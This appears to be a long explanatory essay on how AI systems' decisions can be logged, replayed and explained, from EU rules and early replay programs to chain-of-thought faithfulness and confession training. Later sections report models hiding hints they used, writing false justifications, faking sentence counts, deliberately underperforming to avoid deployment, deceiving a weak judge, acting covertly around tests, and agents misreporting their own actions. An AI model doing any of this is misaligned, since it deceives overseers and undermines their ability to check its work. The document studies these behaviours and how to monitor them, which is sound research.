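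Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right could apply to someone refused a loan, but not to a neighbour stuck behind the delivery robot. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

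These duties are not yet in full effect. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation also depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation.

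Lawsuits may give companies a stronger reason to keep records. Buiten and colleagues argue that producers should not be able to defend themselves by saying that nobody knows why an AI system acted as it did. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, weakens that defence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But the order covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, which would not include the robot's limit of 20% if the robot never stored it.

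### Debrief: running the decision again

Even when a record is complete, someone still has to find the reason for a decision in it. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an early program that used replay to explain the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. In the main example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards, a user reads a summary of the mission, selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason.

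Debrief then works through these steps:

1. It recalls the pilot's situation at that moment, as a list of attributes such as the identity of the other aircraft.
2. It runs the decision again in that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot program still chooses to use its weapons.
3. It removes one attribute and runs the decision again. If the pilot program now chooses something else, the attribute was part of the reason.
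4. It repeats this for the other attributes, and for the details of any attribute that turns out to matter.

Debrief needed seven altered runs to explain the weapons decision. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered, including that it was hostile and that the pilot had permission to engage it. The altered runs also show what the pilot would have done instead, so Debrief could add that the pilot might have flown towards the other aircraft under slightly different circumstances.

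The method needs less storage than a full trace. A typical mission involved more than 6,000 rule firings, but Debrief stored only the changes between decisions, in several hundred pieces. It also left out programming details that a pilot would not care about, because it tested what the decision depended on rather than retelling how the program computed it.

Johnson describes two problems with Debrief. It saved the situation only after the pilot program had chosen an action, and the action might already have changed the situation by then. If the replay did not reproduce the decision, Debrief looked for a mixture of that situation and the previous saved one that did. Debrief could also miss reasons that were absences, such as the lack of a radar contact, because there was no attribute to remove. Programmers could avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown".

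Removing attributes one at a time also amounts to the but-for test, so it misses causes that back each other up, such as a camera and radar that can each trigger a car's brakes. To catch these causes, a program would have to remove attributes in pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attributes.

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found the explanations extremely helpful for judging whether the simulated pilot behaved properly. They often wanted to question the explanations, for example by asking why the program believed it had permission to fire, so Johnson added a way to ask about beliefs. A developer needs to ask about beliefs in the driveway case too, because the robot applied its rule correctly to a false belief about a lamp.

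### Full Spectrum Command: finding the moments to ask about

Debrief could answer questions about a decision, but users had to find the decision first. The army training game Full Spectrum Command gave trainees more help in finding what to ask about. At the end of a mission, the program used its log to mark nine types of event on a timeline. Six were deaths and injuries among the trainee's soldiers, the enemy and civilians. The others were a unit's first contact with the enemy and the start and completion of a platoon's task. Trainees could jump to a mark, watch the scene from above and question a soldier about the platoon's task, progress, organization, losses or ammunition.

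The timeline made it practical to search tens of thousands of entries, but most of its marks recorded results. A reckless order that happened to hurt nobody might get no mark beyond the start and end of the task. Similarly, if the delivery company reviewed only collisions, it would miss the needless stops at the driveway, since they don't cause any.

Van Lent and colleagues took the idea of explaining from a log partly from Debrief, but their program did not rerun decisions under changed conditions. It could report that a squad was waiting to assault a building, but not what would have made the squad start sooner. Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep trainees focused on platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match army doctrine. Removing them made sense for a training product,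 but they were the most useful explanations for anyone correcting the soldiers' rules.

### Reconstructing a skid from a car's log

Full Spectrum Command's log named the tasks and units, but car logs are harder to read because they consist mostly of numbers from separate devices. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes a program that turns such numbers into an account of what happened. The data came from a simulated car that logged a new set of readings every 0.005 seconds, in the format of a real car's internal network. In the main scenario, the car brakes on a motorway exit ramp and skids because its rear wheels lose their grip.

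The program first smooths the data and finds the intervals in which the car was braking, accelerating or turning. It then marks combinations of these, such as braking during a turn, as intervals of interest. For the skid, this reduces the log to about a dozen lines. The car is travelling at 60 mph when the driver brakes lightly, and the driver-assistance system adds some braking 0.06 seconds later. About three seconds later, the driver brakes hard, and the wheel monitor reports a skid within 0.04 seconds.

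This sequence suggests that the driver's hard braking caused the skid, but the order of events does not prove it. Gilpin therefore passes the intervals to two models of how a car works. One describes how a change in one mechanical part increases or decreases another quantity, such as more brake pressure slowing the wheels. The other estimates the forces on each wheel. Both models record which facts support each conclusion, so a user can ask for the grounds of any statement. The resulting explanation is that the car skidded because the force on the rear wheels exceeded their grip, which matches the car's accelerometer data. A mismatch between model and data would also interest an investigator, because it would mean that either the model is inadequate or some part of the car has failed.

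According to its project page, MIT CSAIL's *The Car Can Explain!* aims for explanations that are simple enough for a distracted user but backed by rigorous detail for legal purposes. Gilpin's program achieves this for the car's motion, because it draws the short explanation and the detail behind it from the same models. But it explains why the car skidded, not why the assistance system decided to brake, because the log records the braking command without the rule that led to it. The two models are also separate, so the program cannot tell whether a car is slowing because of its brakes, a hill or both. The driving data came only from simulations, which omit many of the ways a real car can fail.

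### D'BEAST: tracing a choice back to training

All these methods look for the reason for a decision in the situation at the time. If a system has learned its policy, a developer may also want to know which past experiences led it to act that way. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) answers this question for a simulated car by replaying its training instead of the drive.

The car learned by Q-learning. It keeps a table of Q-values, one for every action in every situation it can distinguish, and takes the action with the highest value. After each step in training, it updates one entry:

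Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, γ discounts future rewards, and α sets how far the entry moves. If the step ends the drive, the update has no term for future rewards. The car earns reward for progress and loses points for certain events, such as 100 for leaving the road and 1 for putting a corner of the car in the oncoming lane.

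Irfan and colleagues call an update a bad experience if such an event happened during that step. They logged every update, so they could rebuild the table exactly by repeating the updates in order from the same starting table. They did this in three ways:

- FULL repeats every update and reproduces the trained car.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but cancels their penalties.

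The full driving task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. FULL reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and SKIP and NEUTRALIZE from none. In an earlier stage of training with only a pedestrian, FULL succeeded 34 times, SKIP 32 times and NEUTRALIZE 10 times. NEUTRALIZE, which cancelled the penalties, probably did worse there than SKIP, which deleted the experiences, because a car that keeps a dangerous experience without its penalty learns that the dangerous move brings progress, whereas it learns nothing from a deleted experience.

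Irfan and colleagues next explained single decisions. They used drives in which FULL succeeded and one of the altered cars failed, and looked for the last decision in the two seconds before the failure at which FULL would have acted differently. This gave 47 distinct decisions, each with the failed car's action as the foil. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that changed FULL's choice when deleted or neutralized.

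They found such a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 cases FULL then switched to the failing car's action. The median group contained one experience. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier times when the same action in the same situation had ended badly. Deleting the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the decision.

In one example, FULL steers left and brakes at a point where SKIP drives straight on, accelerates and leaves the road. The explanation is a single step in training episode 435, when the car drove straight on in the same situation and left the road. The table shows how strongly FULL favors steering left over going straight under each treatment of that step.

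| Treatment of the experience from episode 435 | Preference for left and brake |
|---|---|
| Kept in full | +6.14 |
| Kept without its penalty | +0.48 |
| Deleted | −1.49 |

Without the experience, the car would go straight; with it, the car's preference shifts toward steering left by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of these, about three quarters. The other 1.97 come from the rest of the experience, mainly that the drive ended there and earned nothing more. Without the penalty, the car would still steer left, but only just, so a small change elsewhere in its training could reverse the choice. A developer could not have learned this by deleting the whole experience.

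Irfan and colleagues also tested whether the explained decisions affected the driving. They let an altered car drive up to the decision and then handed control to FULL. FULL reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, and in none after they removed the experiences that explained the decision. In the other six, the decision came so close to the edge of the road that FULL could not recover either. The three successes suggest that the experiences can matter in practice, but three cases are very few.

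Most of the explanations also describe what FULL would have done, not what it did, because it passed through the explained situation in only 38 of the 140 drives behind these decisions. Many choices on the full task were nearly ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions. A single experience can easily change the decision in a near-tie, so the small groups don't necessarily identify strong reasons. Deleting ordinary experiences also changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases where there were any to delete.

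The replay is exact only for a fixed log. If the car had stayed on the road in episode 435, it would have explored differently afterwards, and the later log entries would be different. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so another run might have produced other explanations. The car also represented its surroundings with just seven coarse features, which allowed it to store its values in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each situation, and one training example can slightly change its response to many situations. Finding exactly what it would have learned without that example generally means retraining it, which takes too much computation to repeat for every question about a large model. Irfan and colleagues suggest using cases like theirs, where the exact answer is available, to check the approximate methods that larger systems need.

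## Whether the explanation is true to the decision

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. "Stopped: apparent reversing light" is faithful to the driveway stop even though no light was on, because the robot mistakenly detected one and this pushed its estimate over the limit. "Stopped: car very close to the pavement" sounds just as reasonable, but even if many people accept it, it is a rationalization if the car's distance from the pavement had no effect on the estimate.

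Researchers can measure how plausible an explanation sounds, or how satisfied people are with it, without knowing how the system works. To measure faithfulness or soundness, they need evidence about the system itself. An explanation can be sound, meaning true of the system, without being faithful to a particular decision. For example, "The robot stops for dogs" may be true of the robot but not explain why it stopped when no dog was in sight.

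### Where the reasons come from

An explanation is most likely to be faithful if a program generates it directly from the rule that fired. The delivery robot compares an estimate with a limit, so it can report both numbers. But the names used in the explanation can still mislead. If an engineer has named a detector "reversing light" when it responds to any bright patch at the back of a car, readers will assume that the robot can tell a lamp from a shiny bumper. A rule can also fire without having any effect, for instance if an emergency brake has already stopped the robot.

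Large neural networks mostly have no such rules to read. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional distinction between models that people can understand directly and models so complex that they need secondary methods to explain them. One such method fits a simpler model to the network's decisions, but the simpler model may reach the same decisions in a different way. Another produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the output. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) cites tests in which many saliency maps stayed the same after researchers randomized the network's weights. Such a map cannot show what the trained network learned to look for. In driving systems, saliency maps have sometimes highlighted road edges that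 the policy never used.

Patapati and colleagues conclude that a car should produce its action and its explanation in the same pass through one network, which they expect to eliminate mismatches. Their system, XYZ-Drive, takes in a camera image, a map and the next waypoint. One part of its output sets the steering and speed, and another starts a short written explanation. The system succeeded in 95% of its test episodes, but they did not test whether the explanations matched the decisions. Sharing a network lets the explanation draw on the real causes of the action but doesn't guarantee that it will. The training objective they give penalizes bad driving and has no term for the text. A separate collision monitor can also override the network, and the text may then explain a command that the car did not carry out.

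The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask a language model. A separate model that receives only the scene and the action, like the one in the simulated taxi, has to guess the reason. A system that is itself a language model may have access to more, but it learned to write from human text, so it can give the reason a person would have had instead of its own. In both cases, the explanation is equally fluent whether or not it is correct.

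### Rationale generation

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) set out to produce plausible reasons of this kind. In *Rationalization*, they trained a program to explain an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They state that the explanations need not reflect the real decision process and that they give up absolute accuracy for speed.

The agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river with floating logs. Ehsan and colleagues built the explainer as follows:

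1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of an action and a spoken reason.
2. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any move.
3. They trained a neural network of the kind used for machine translation to turn a description of a move into a suitable sentence. The description contained the frog's position and the layout of the board before the move, the action, and the position and layout afterwards.

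The network produced the right type of sentence for 69% to 80% of test moves, depending on the map. Always using the most common type would have scored 17% to 20%. This score, which the paper calls accuracy, measures agreement with what people would say. The network received no information about how the agent had valued its options, so two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. It did receive the result of the move, so it could mention a danger that the agent had not foreseen.

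In a second experiment, 53 people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves. One gave the generated rationalizations, one announced its actions ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values of its options. People were most satisfied with the rationalizing robot and least satisfied with the numerical one, even though the numbers were probably closest to the agent's real reasons. No robot in the study put its real reasons into plain words, so people may have preferred sentences to numbers.

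In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained a new version of the explainer directly on players' sentences. They also dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses. One version of the explainer received only the 7-by-7 grid of squares around the frog, while a second received the whole board. The first version's explanation for a move to the right was that there were cars to the left and in front. The second version's explanation for the same move was that a more central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

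Both reasons are sensible, but they differed because the explainers had different views of the board, not because of anything in the agent. Ehsan and colleagues had found that an agent could learn to play well with a limited view, so the whole-board explainer may cite things that such an agent never used. Participants generally preferred the more detailed explanations, which this version was designed to give.

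### The case against rationalizing robots

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue in *Explaining in Time* (2021) that robots sharing spaces with the public should not give explanations that are plausible but untrue to the decision. People act on a robot's explanation and use it to predict what the robot will do next, so a false one may lead them to rely on behaviour that never comes. After a failure, they also need to know whether the robot dropped something by accident or let go because it had misunderstood an instruction, and a merely plausible explanation could fit either case.

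The argument is strongest for explanations that appeal to social norms. A robot might bump into someone, apologize and say it was only trying to help. Arnold and colleagues call this explanation "crass and manipulative" if no rule about helping influenced the robot's choice, because the robot is claiming a consideration for others that it does not have.

In one of their cases, a real delivery robot in Pittsburgh was waiting for a crossing signal on the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed to get off the street. The robot was waiting where it had been designed to wait, and it had no concept of blocking anybody. A rationalizing robot might have explained that it was keeping the crossing safe for everyone. The company promised to change the robot's mapping so that it would no longer block such kerbs, a repair that the rationalization would not have suggested.

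Arnold and colleagues accept that a person on the street cannot wait for a full audit of the robot's software. But they treat the lack of time as a reason to design robots whose true reasons are quickly available. Their proposal is to write the robot's objectives and norms in a formal language that the planner uses to choose actions and that people can also read. In their example, a robot is shopping for its owner and can afford a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. It has two instructions:

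- For every object x, eventually leave the shop holding x.
- For every object x, never leave the shop holding x without having bought it.

The ban on shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot will not break it, no matter how many extra objects it could bring by doing so. Where instructions have equal priority, the robot multiplies the violations of each by a weight, adds up the results, and prefers the option with the smaller total. If the owner asks why it brought only the glasses, the robot can answer that also taking the watch would have meant leaving with something it had not bought, and the norm behind that answer did determine the choice. However, somebody has to write the norms down, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet efficient enough for many real situations.

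The best reply is that people rationalize too. They often don't consciously know what caused their behaviour and make up plausible reasons when pressed, yet others still accept these reasons as somewhat informative. Ehsan and colleagues base their approach on this observation, and add that people can use other methods when they need a deeper explanation. A faithful list of option values may also mean nothing to a passer-by, whereas "there is a car in front of me" is useful information about the surroundings, whatever caused the robot to move.

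This defence works for descriptions of the scene, but less well for claims about causes. Guesses about other people's motives are often right because people have similar motives. Ehsan and colleagues chose Frogger partly because learning programs do not play it as humans do, so a human's reason for a move is less likely to be the agent's. They also want explanations to help operators report bugs or give an agent more training, and for those purposes a wrong reason can be worse than none. A robot could still offer a generated reason if it labelled the reason as a guess and its developers kept such guesses out of the decision record.

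### How to test an explanation

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. A developer who has the delivery robot's record can do this by replay:

1. Replay the original camera frame and check that the robot stops again.
2. Paint out the glow, which is the stated cause.
3. As a control, restore the glow and paint a patch of the same size over something unrelated, such as a dustbin.
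4. Restore the dustbin and change the cause named in a rival explanation, here by moving the car further from the pavement.

The results might look like this:

| Change to the frame | Estimated chance that the car moves | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | Stop |
| Glow painted out | 0.06 | Cross |
| Dustbin painted out | 0.25 | Stop |
| Car moved back | 0.26 | Stop |

The control matters because a painted patch might confuse the detector simply by looking unlike its training pictures. If the robot had also crossed when the dustbin disappeared, the fact that it crossed when the glow was removed would prove little. Here the glow passes the test, and the car's distance fails because moving the car did not even change the estimate.

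Checking the estimate as well as the decision helps, because a factor can contribute to the estimate without changing the decision. If the glow had added only 0.05, removing it would have left an estimate of 0.21, and the robot would still have stopped. Like Debrief, the test can also miss a real cause when a second cause would have produced the same decision.

When developers cannot alter the inputs, they can test whether an explanation helps people predict new decisions. Suppose the robot passes 40 parked cars and stops at only the four with a bright patch at the rear. Twelve of the 40 are close to the pavement, including one of the four. Someone who has learned about the glow and can see the bright patches predicts all 40 decisions correctly. Someone who believes the robot stops for cars close to the pavement expects 12 stops and is right about only 26 of the 40. A person with no explanation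 who always guessed "cross" would be right about 36. Without that comparison, 26 correct answers out of 40 might look like modest evidence of understanding.

An explanation that yields good predictions may still be unfaithful, since the late hour of the stops might predict them as well as the glow does. To tell which explanation is right, the developer needs cases in which the hour and the glow lead to different predictions, such as an overcast afternoon or low sun in the morning.

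### What language models write before they answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not describe how the model actually reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model used. That reasoning is hard to observe, so researchers mostly look for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. The paper reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without any attempt to mislead the models.

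Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the model did not need that half. If the answer changes to fit an inserted mistake, the model was using the text. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models in such experiments could still reach the correct answer despite the inserted errors. A model that did so may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. The same paper reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

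In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer, and another was hidden in what looked like the question's metadata. After confirming that a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a more worrying class of hint, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

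Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would also report it more faithfully. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

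These models are now old, and Anthropic pointed out that the questions were artificial and easy enough to answer without writing out any reasoning. On a harder task, a model may have to write down the steps it depends on. The hint test also measures nothing when a model ignores the hints, and it detects only one kind of omission, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

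Other evidence shows that written reasoning can affect what a model does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of models that often wrote that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added them. The remarks therefore passed the test of changing a stated cause to see whether the behavior changes. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

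A readable and complete chain of thought may be useful to someone who has to catch dangerous actions, even without proof that it is faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It treats faithfulness as a separate question, so a model could score well on both measures by writing a clear and sufficient argument that it had not used.

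Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding models for how their reasoning looks may make it less faithful. Rewarding only the final answers might have a similar effect, because the same network produces the reasoning and the answers. Developers who use the reasoning to find and close loopholes in training could also, over several rounds, favour models whose reasoning does not reveal such loopholes.

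Models may also need to write down less as they improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, omissions from written reasoning could become more common even if developers put no pressure on it.

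Deployed agents have also given people false accounts of their own actions. A developer whose only explanation comes from the agent itself should therefore check it against an independent record of what the agent did.

### Training models to report their own failings

One response is to train models to give a second, more honest account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a report, called a confession, after each answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Training rewards the report separately from the answer, and only for honesty, so admitting a violation cannot reduce the answer's reward.

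In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure counts cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations left unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. OpenAI attributes almost all of the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. It describes the work as a proof of concept.

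*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might be the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. If a real solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. A denial in the confession might also deceive the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If that evidence convinces the judge more than half the time, training will favour admitting the trick. An experiment with a weak judge supported this. The model learned to deceive the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

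The argument depends on the judge being fairly likely to catch a false denial. If the judge would probably never find what a model did wrong, a report that everything is in order may be as hard to check as the original answer, and denial could be rewarded as much as honesty. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out problems they did not think of, which a chain of thought might reveal.

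A confession also covers whether a model followed its instructions, which is different from why it acted as it did. In one test, a model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. After training, its confessions seemed to get worse on this test. Barak and colleagues read them and found that the model mostly admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly give the reason. Similarly, monitors were often worse at detecting the influence of a hint from confessions than from the chain of thought. At the driveway, the robot's honest confession might be that it had followed its collision rule and delivered the parcel late, which would be accurate but would not mention the glow.

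### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to look inside the model, so that the explanation does not depend on what the model chooses to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an activation, a long list of numbers that represents part of a language model's internal state. They use two further copies of the model. One turns the activation x into a text description, and the other has only that description from which to produce a reconstruction, x̂:

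x → description → x̂.

Training rewards the pair for making x̂ as close as possible to x, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Unlike MIND, which picks names from a fixed list, this method can describe things nobody anticipated.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave an ethical justification, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder, the method detected such unspoken awareness more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it. A developer who read only the ethical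 justification might have been too confident that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

The descriptions could be rationalizations too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training does not directly reward faithful or even understandable descriptions. A mostly correct description could contain a false detail and still allow a good reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and these agents did better than agents without it. This result is stronger evidence than the readability of the descriptions, because the correct answer was known in advance.

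Even an accurate description of an activation shows only that some information was present when the model acted. The model may have represented the scenario as a test but refused for another reason. To find out whether the refusal depended on that representation, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model still refused, with an unrelated change to its internal state as a control.

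Lindsey argues that as written reasoning reveals less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. For now, developers can use the descriptions to decide what to test, but should not change a rule based on a description alone.

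## Telling a bad rule from bad information or bad luck

A faithful explanation shows a developer what produced a decision. To repair the system, the developer also has to judge whether the decision was justified. Stopping at the driveway was wrong given the facts, because the car was off, but right given the robot's estimate of the situation. The developer should therefore look for the fault in the estimate.

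### Five verdicts

After a bad result, a reviewer can reach any of five verdicts, which call for different repairs.

| Verdict | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | The robot takes a reflection for a reversing light and stops | Improve the detector or add another source of evidence |
| Wrong rule | The robot detects a car turning in from the street but crosses anyway, because its rule covers only parked cars | Rewrite the rule to cover moving cars |
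| Wrong weights among goals | A robot carrying urgent medicine waits as long as one carrying a book, because delay costs 20 units for every parcel | Have the people responsible for the service set new costs |
| Faulty execution | The robot decides to stop, but its wet brakes slip and it rolls into the driveway | Repair the brakes |
| Sound decision, bad outcome | The robot correctly estimates a 6% chance that a car will move and crosses, and the car hits it | Pay for the damage and leave the rule alone |

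With a decision record and replay, a developer can check for most of these. If the motors did something other than what the robot had chosen, the execution was faulty. If the robot chooses well when the developer replays the decision with corrected inputs, the information was wrong. If it still chooses badly, the fault is in the rule or the weights. Weights are strictly part of the rule, but they need a separate diagnosis because no experiment can establish, for example, how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision. A rule that ignores moving cars, by contrast, fails by the designers' own standards.

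The developer should attribute an incident to bad luck only if every check finds no fault. One incident can involve several faults, so the developer should finish the checks even after finding the first.

The result alone rarely shows whether a rule was at fault. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot near Los Angeles that patrolled a boardwalk and advised people not to litter. After a fight broke out nearby, a distressed bystander pressed its buttons to reach the police. No call went through, and the robot continued its patrol. A button may have been broken, which would be faulty execution, or the designers may never have given the robot a rule for emergencies, which would be a fault in its rules. The bystander would have seen the same thing in either case.

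### Why a higher limit would be the wrong repair

A developer who receives many complaints about needless stops might raise the robot's limit from 0.2 to 0.3. The robot would then have crossed at its estimate of 0.26 instead of stopping. But suppose that at the next driveway a driver is sitting in a parked car, and the robot correctly estimates a 25% chance that the car will move. It would cross there too, with an expected loss of 25 units, compared with 20 for waiting.

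The limit is the penalty for waiting divided by the penalty for a collision, so 0.3 would be right only if the penalty for waiting were 30 units instead of 20, or the penalty for a collision about 67 instead of 100. Raising the limit to 0.3 therefore means deciding that delay is 50% worse than the designers thought, or that a collision is a third less serious, and a reflection on a parked car is not evidence for either.

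The wrong repair can still look like a success. Suppose that a share f of the stops with estimates between 0.2 and 0.3 come from reflections, where the true chance of movement is 6%, and that in all the others it is 25%. Raising the limit saves 14 units at each reflection and loses 5 at each of the others, so the average gain per stop is

14f − 5(1 − f),

which is positive if f is above 5/19, or about 26%. If half the stops come from reflections, the company gains 4.5 units per stop and may consider the problem solved. A detector that recognized reflections would have gained 7 units per stop, and the robot would still wait for drivers who were about to leave.

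### Judging a decision by its result

Reviewers usually know how things turned out, and this affects their verdicts. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in five studies with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one scenario, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that had a known 8% risk of death. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better if the patient survived than if the patient died, although they had all the relevant information the doctor had. Most of those who were asked whether outcomes should count thought they should not.

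A delivery company could easily make the same mistake. If its robots cross 100 driveways where the chance of a collision is 6%, they will have about six collisions, at a total cost of 600 units. Waiting at all 100 would have cost 2,000. Crossing is the better policy, but someone who reviews only the six collisions may tighten the limit after each one.

Outcomes are not irrelevant, however. The participants in the experiment knew the true risk, whereas a developer can't be sure that the robot's 6% was accurate. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that this robot's detector has failed, in which case cars like this one would really move half the time. After a collision, that chance rises to

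(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.06) ≈ 0.30.

A 30% chance that the detector is broken is a good reason to inspect it, but not to change the limit. To judge the decision, a reviewer can read the record up to the moment it was made and write down a verdict before learning the result.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised a procedure for judging decisions systematically in the mid-1970s. In an After-Action Review, a leader collects data on a training exercise, restates its objectives and asks the soldiers open questions about what happened. The group agrees on an account, discusses what fell short and why, and ends with a plan for future training. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted this for a single person assessing an AI agent. The group at Oregon State University, which includes Margaret Burnett and Alan Fern, set out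 seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the setting and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor states what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the agent and describes what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, with the help of the agent's own explanation.
6. The assessor proposes changes to the decision and may also judge whether to trust the agent with decisions like it.
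7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for further decisions, the assessor sums up what went well, what went badly and what the agent could do differently.

Step 3 may reduce outcome bias, because the assessor commits to an expectation before seeing the result. The studies did not test this.

Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure on a strategy game in which two programs buy troops over as many as 40 rounds and attack each other's bases. Eleven students took part in the first study. Many found that the questions kept their thinking organized, though some also found them repetitive. In the second study, 22 students saw either an explanation that gave only the values the program had assigned to its options or one that also included its predictions of what would happen next.

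The students who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from those who saw only the values. Students who saw only the values disagreed with the program's strategy, for instance by asking why it had not spent all its money. Some of those who saw the predictions found a factual mistake, such as the program preparing for an attack in one part of the map when the attack came in another. An assessor therefore needs to see a system's estimates as well as its preferences to tell wrong information from a wrong rule.

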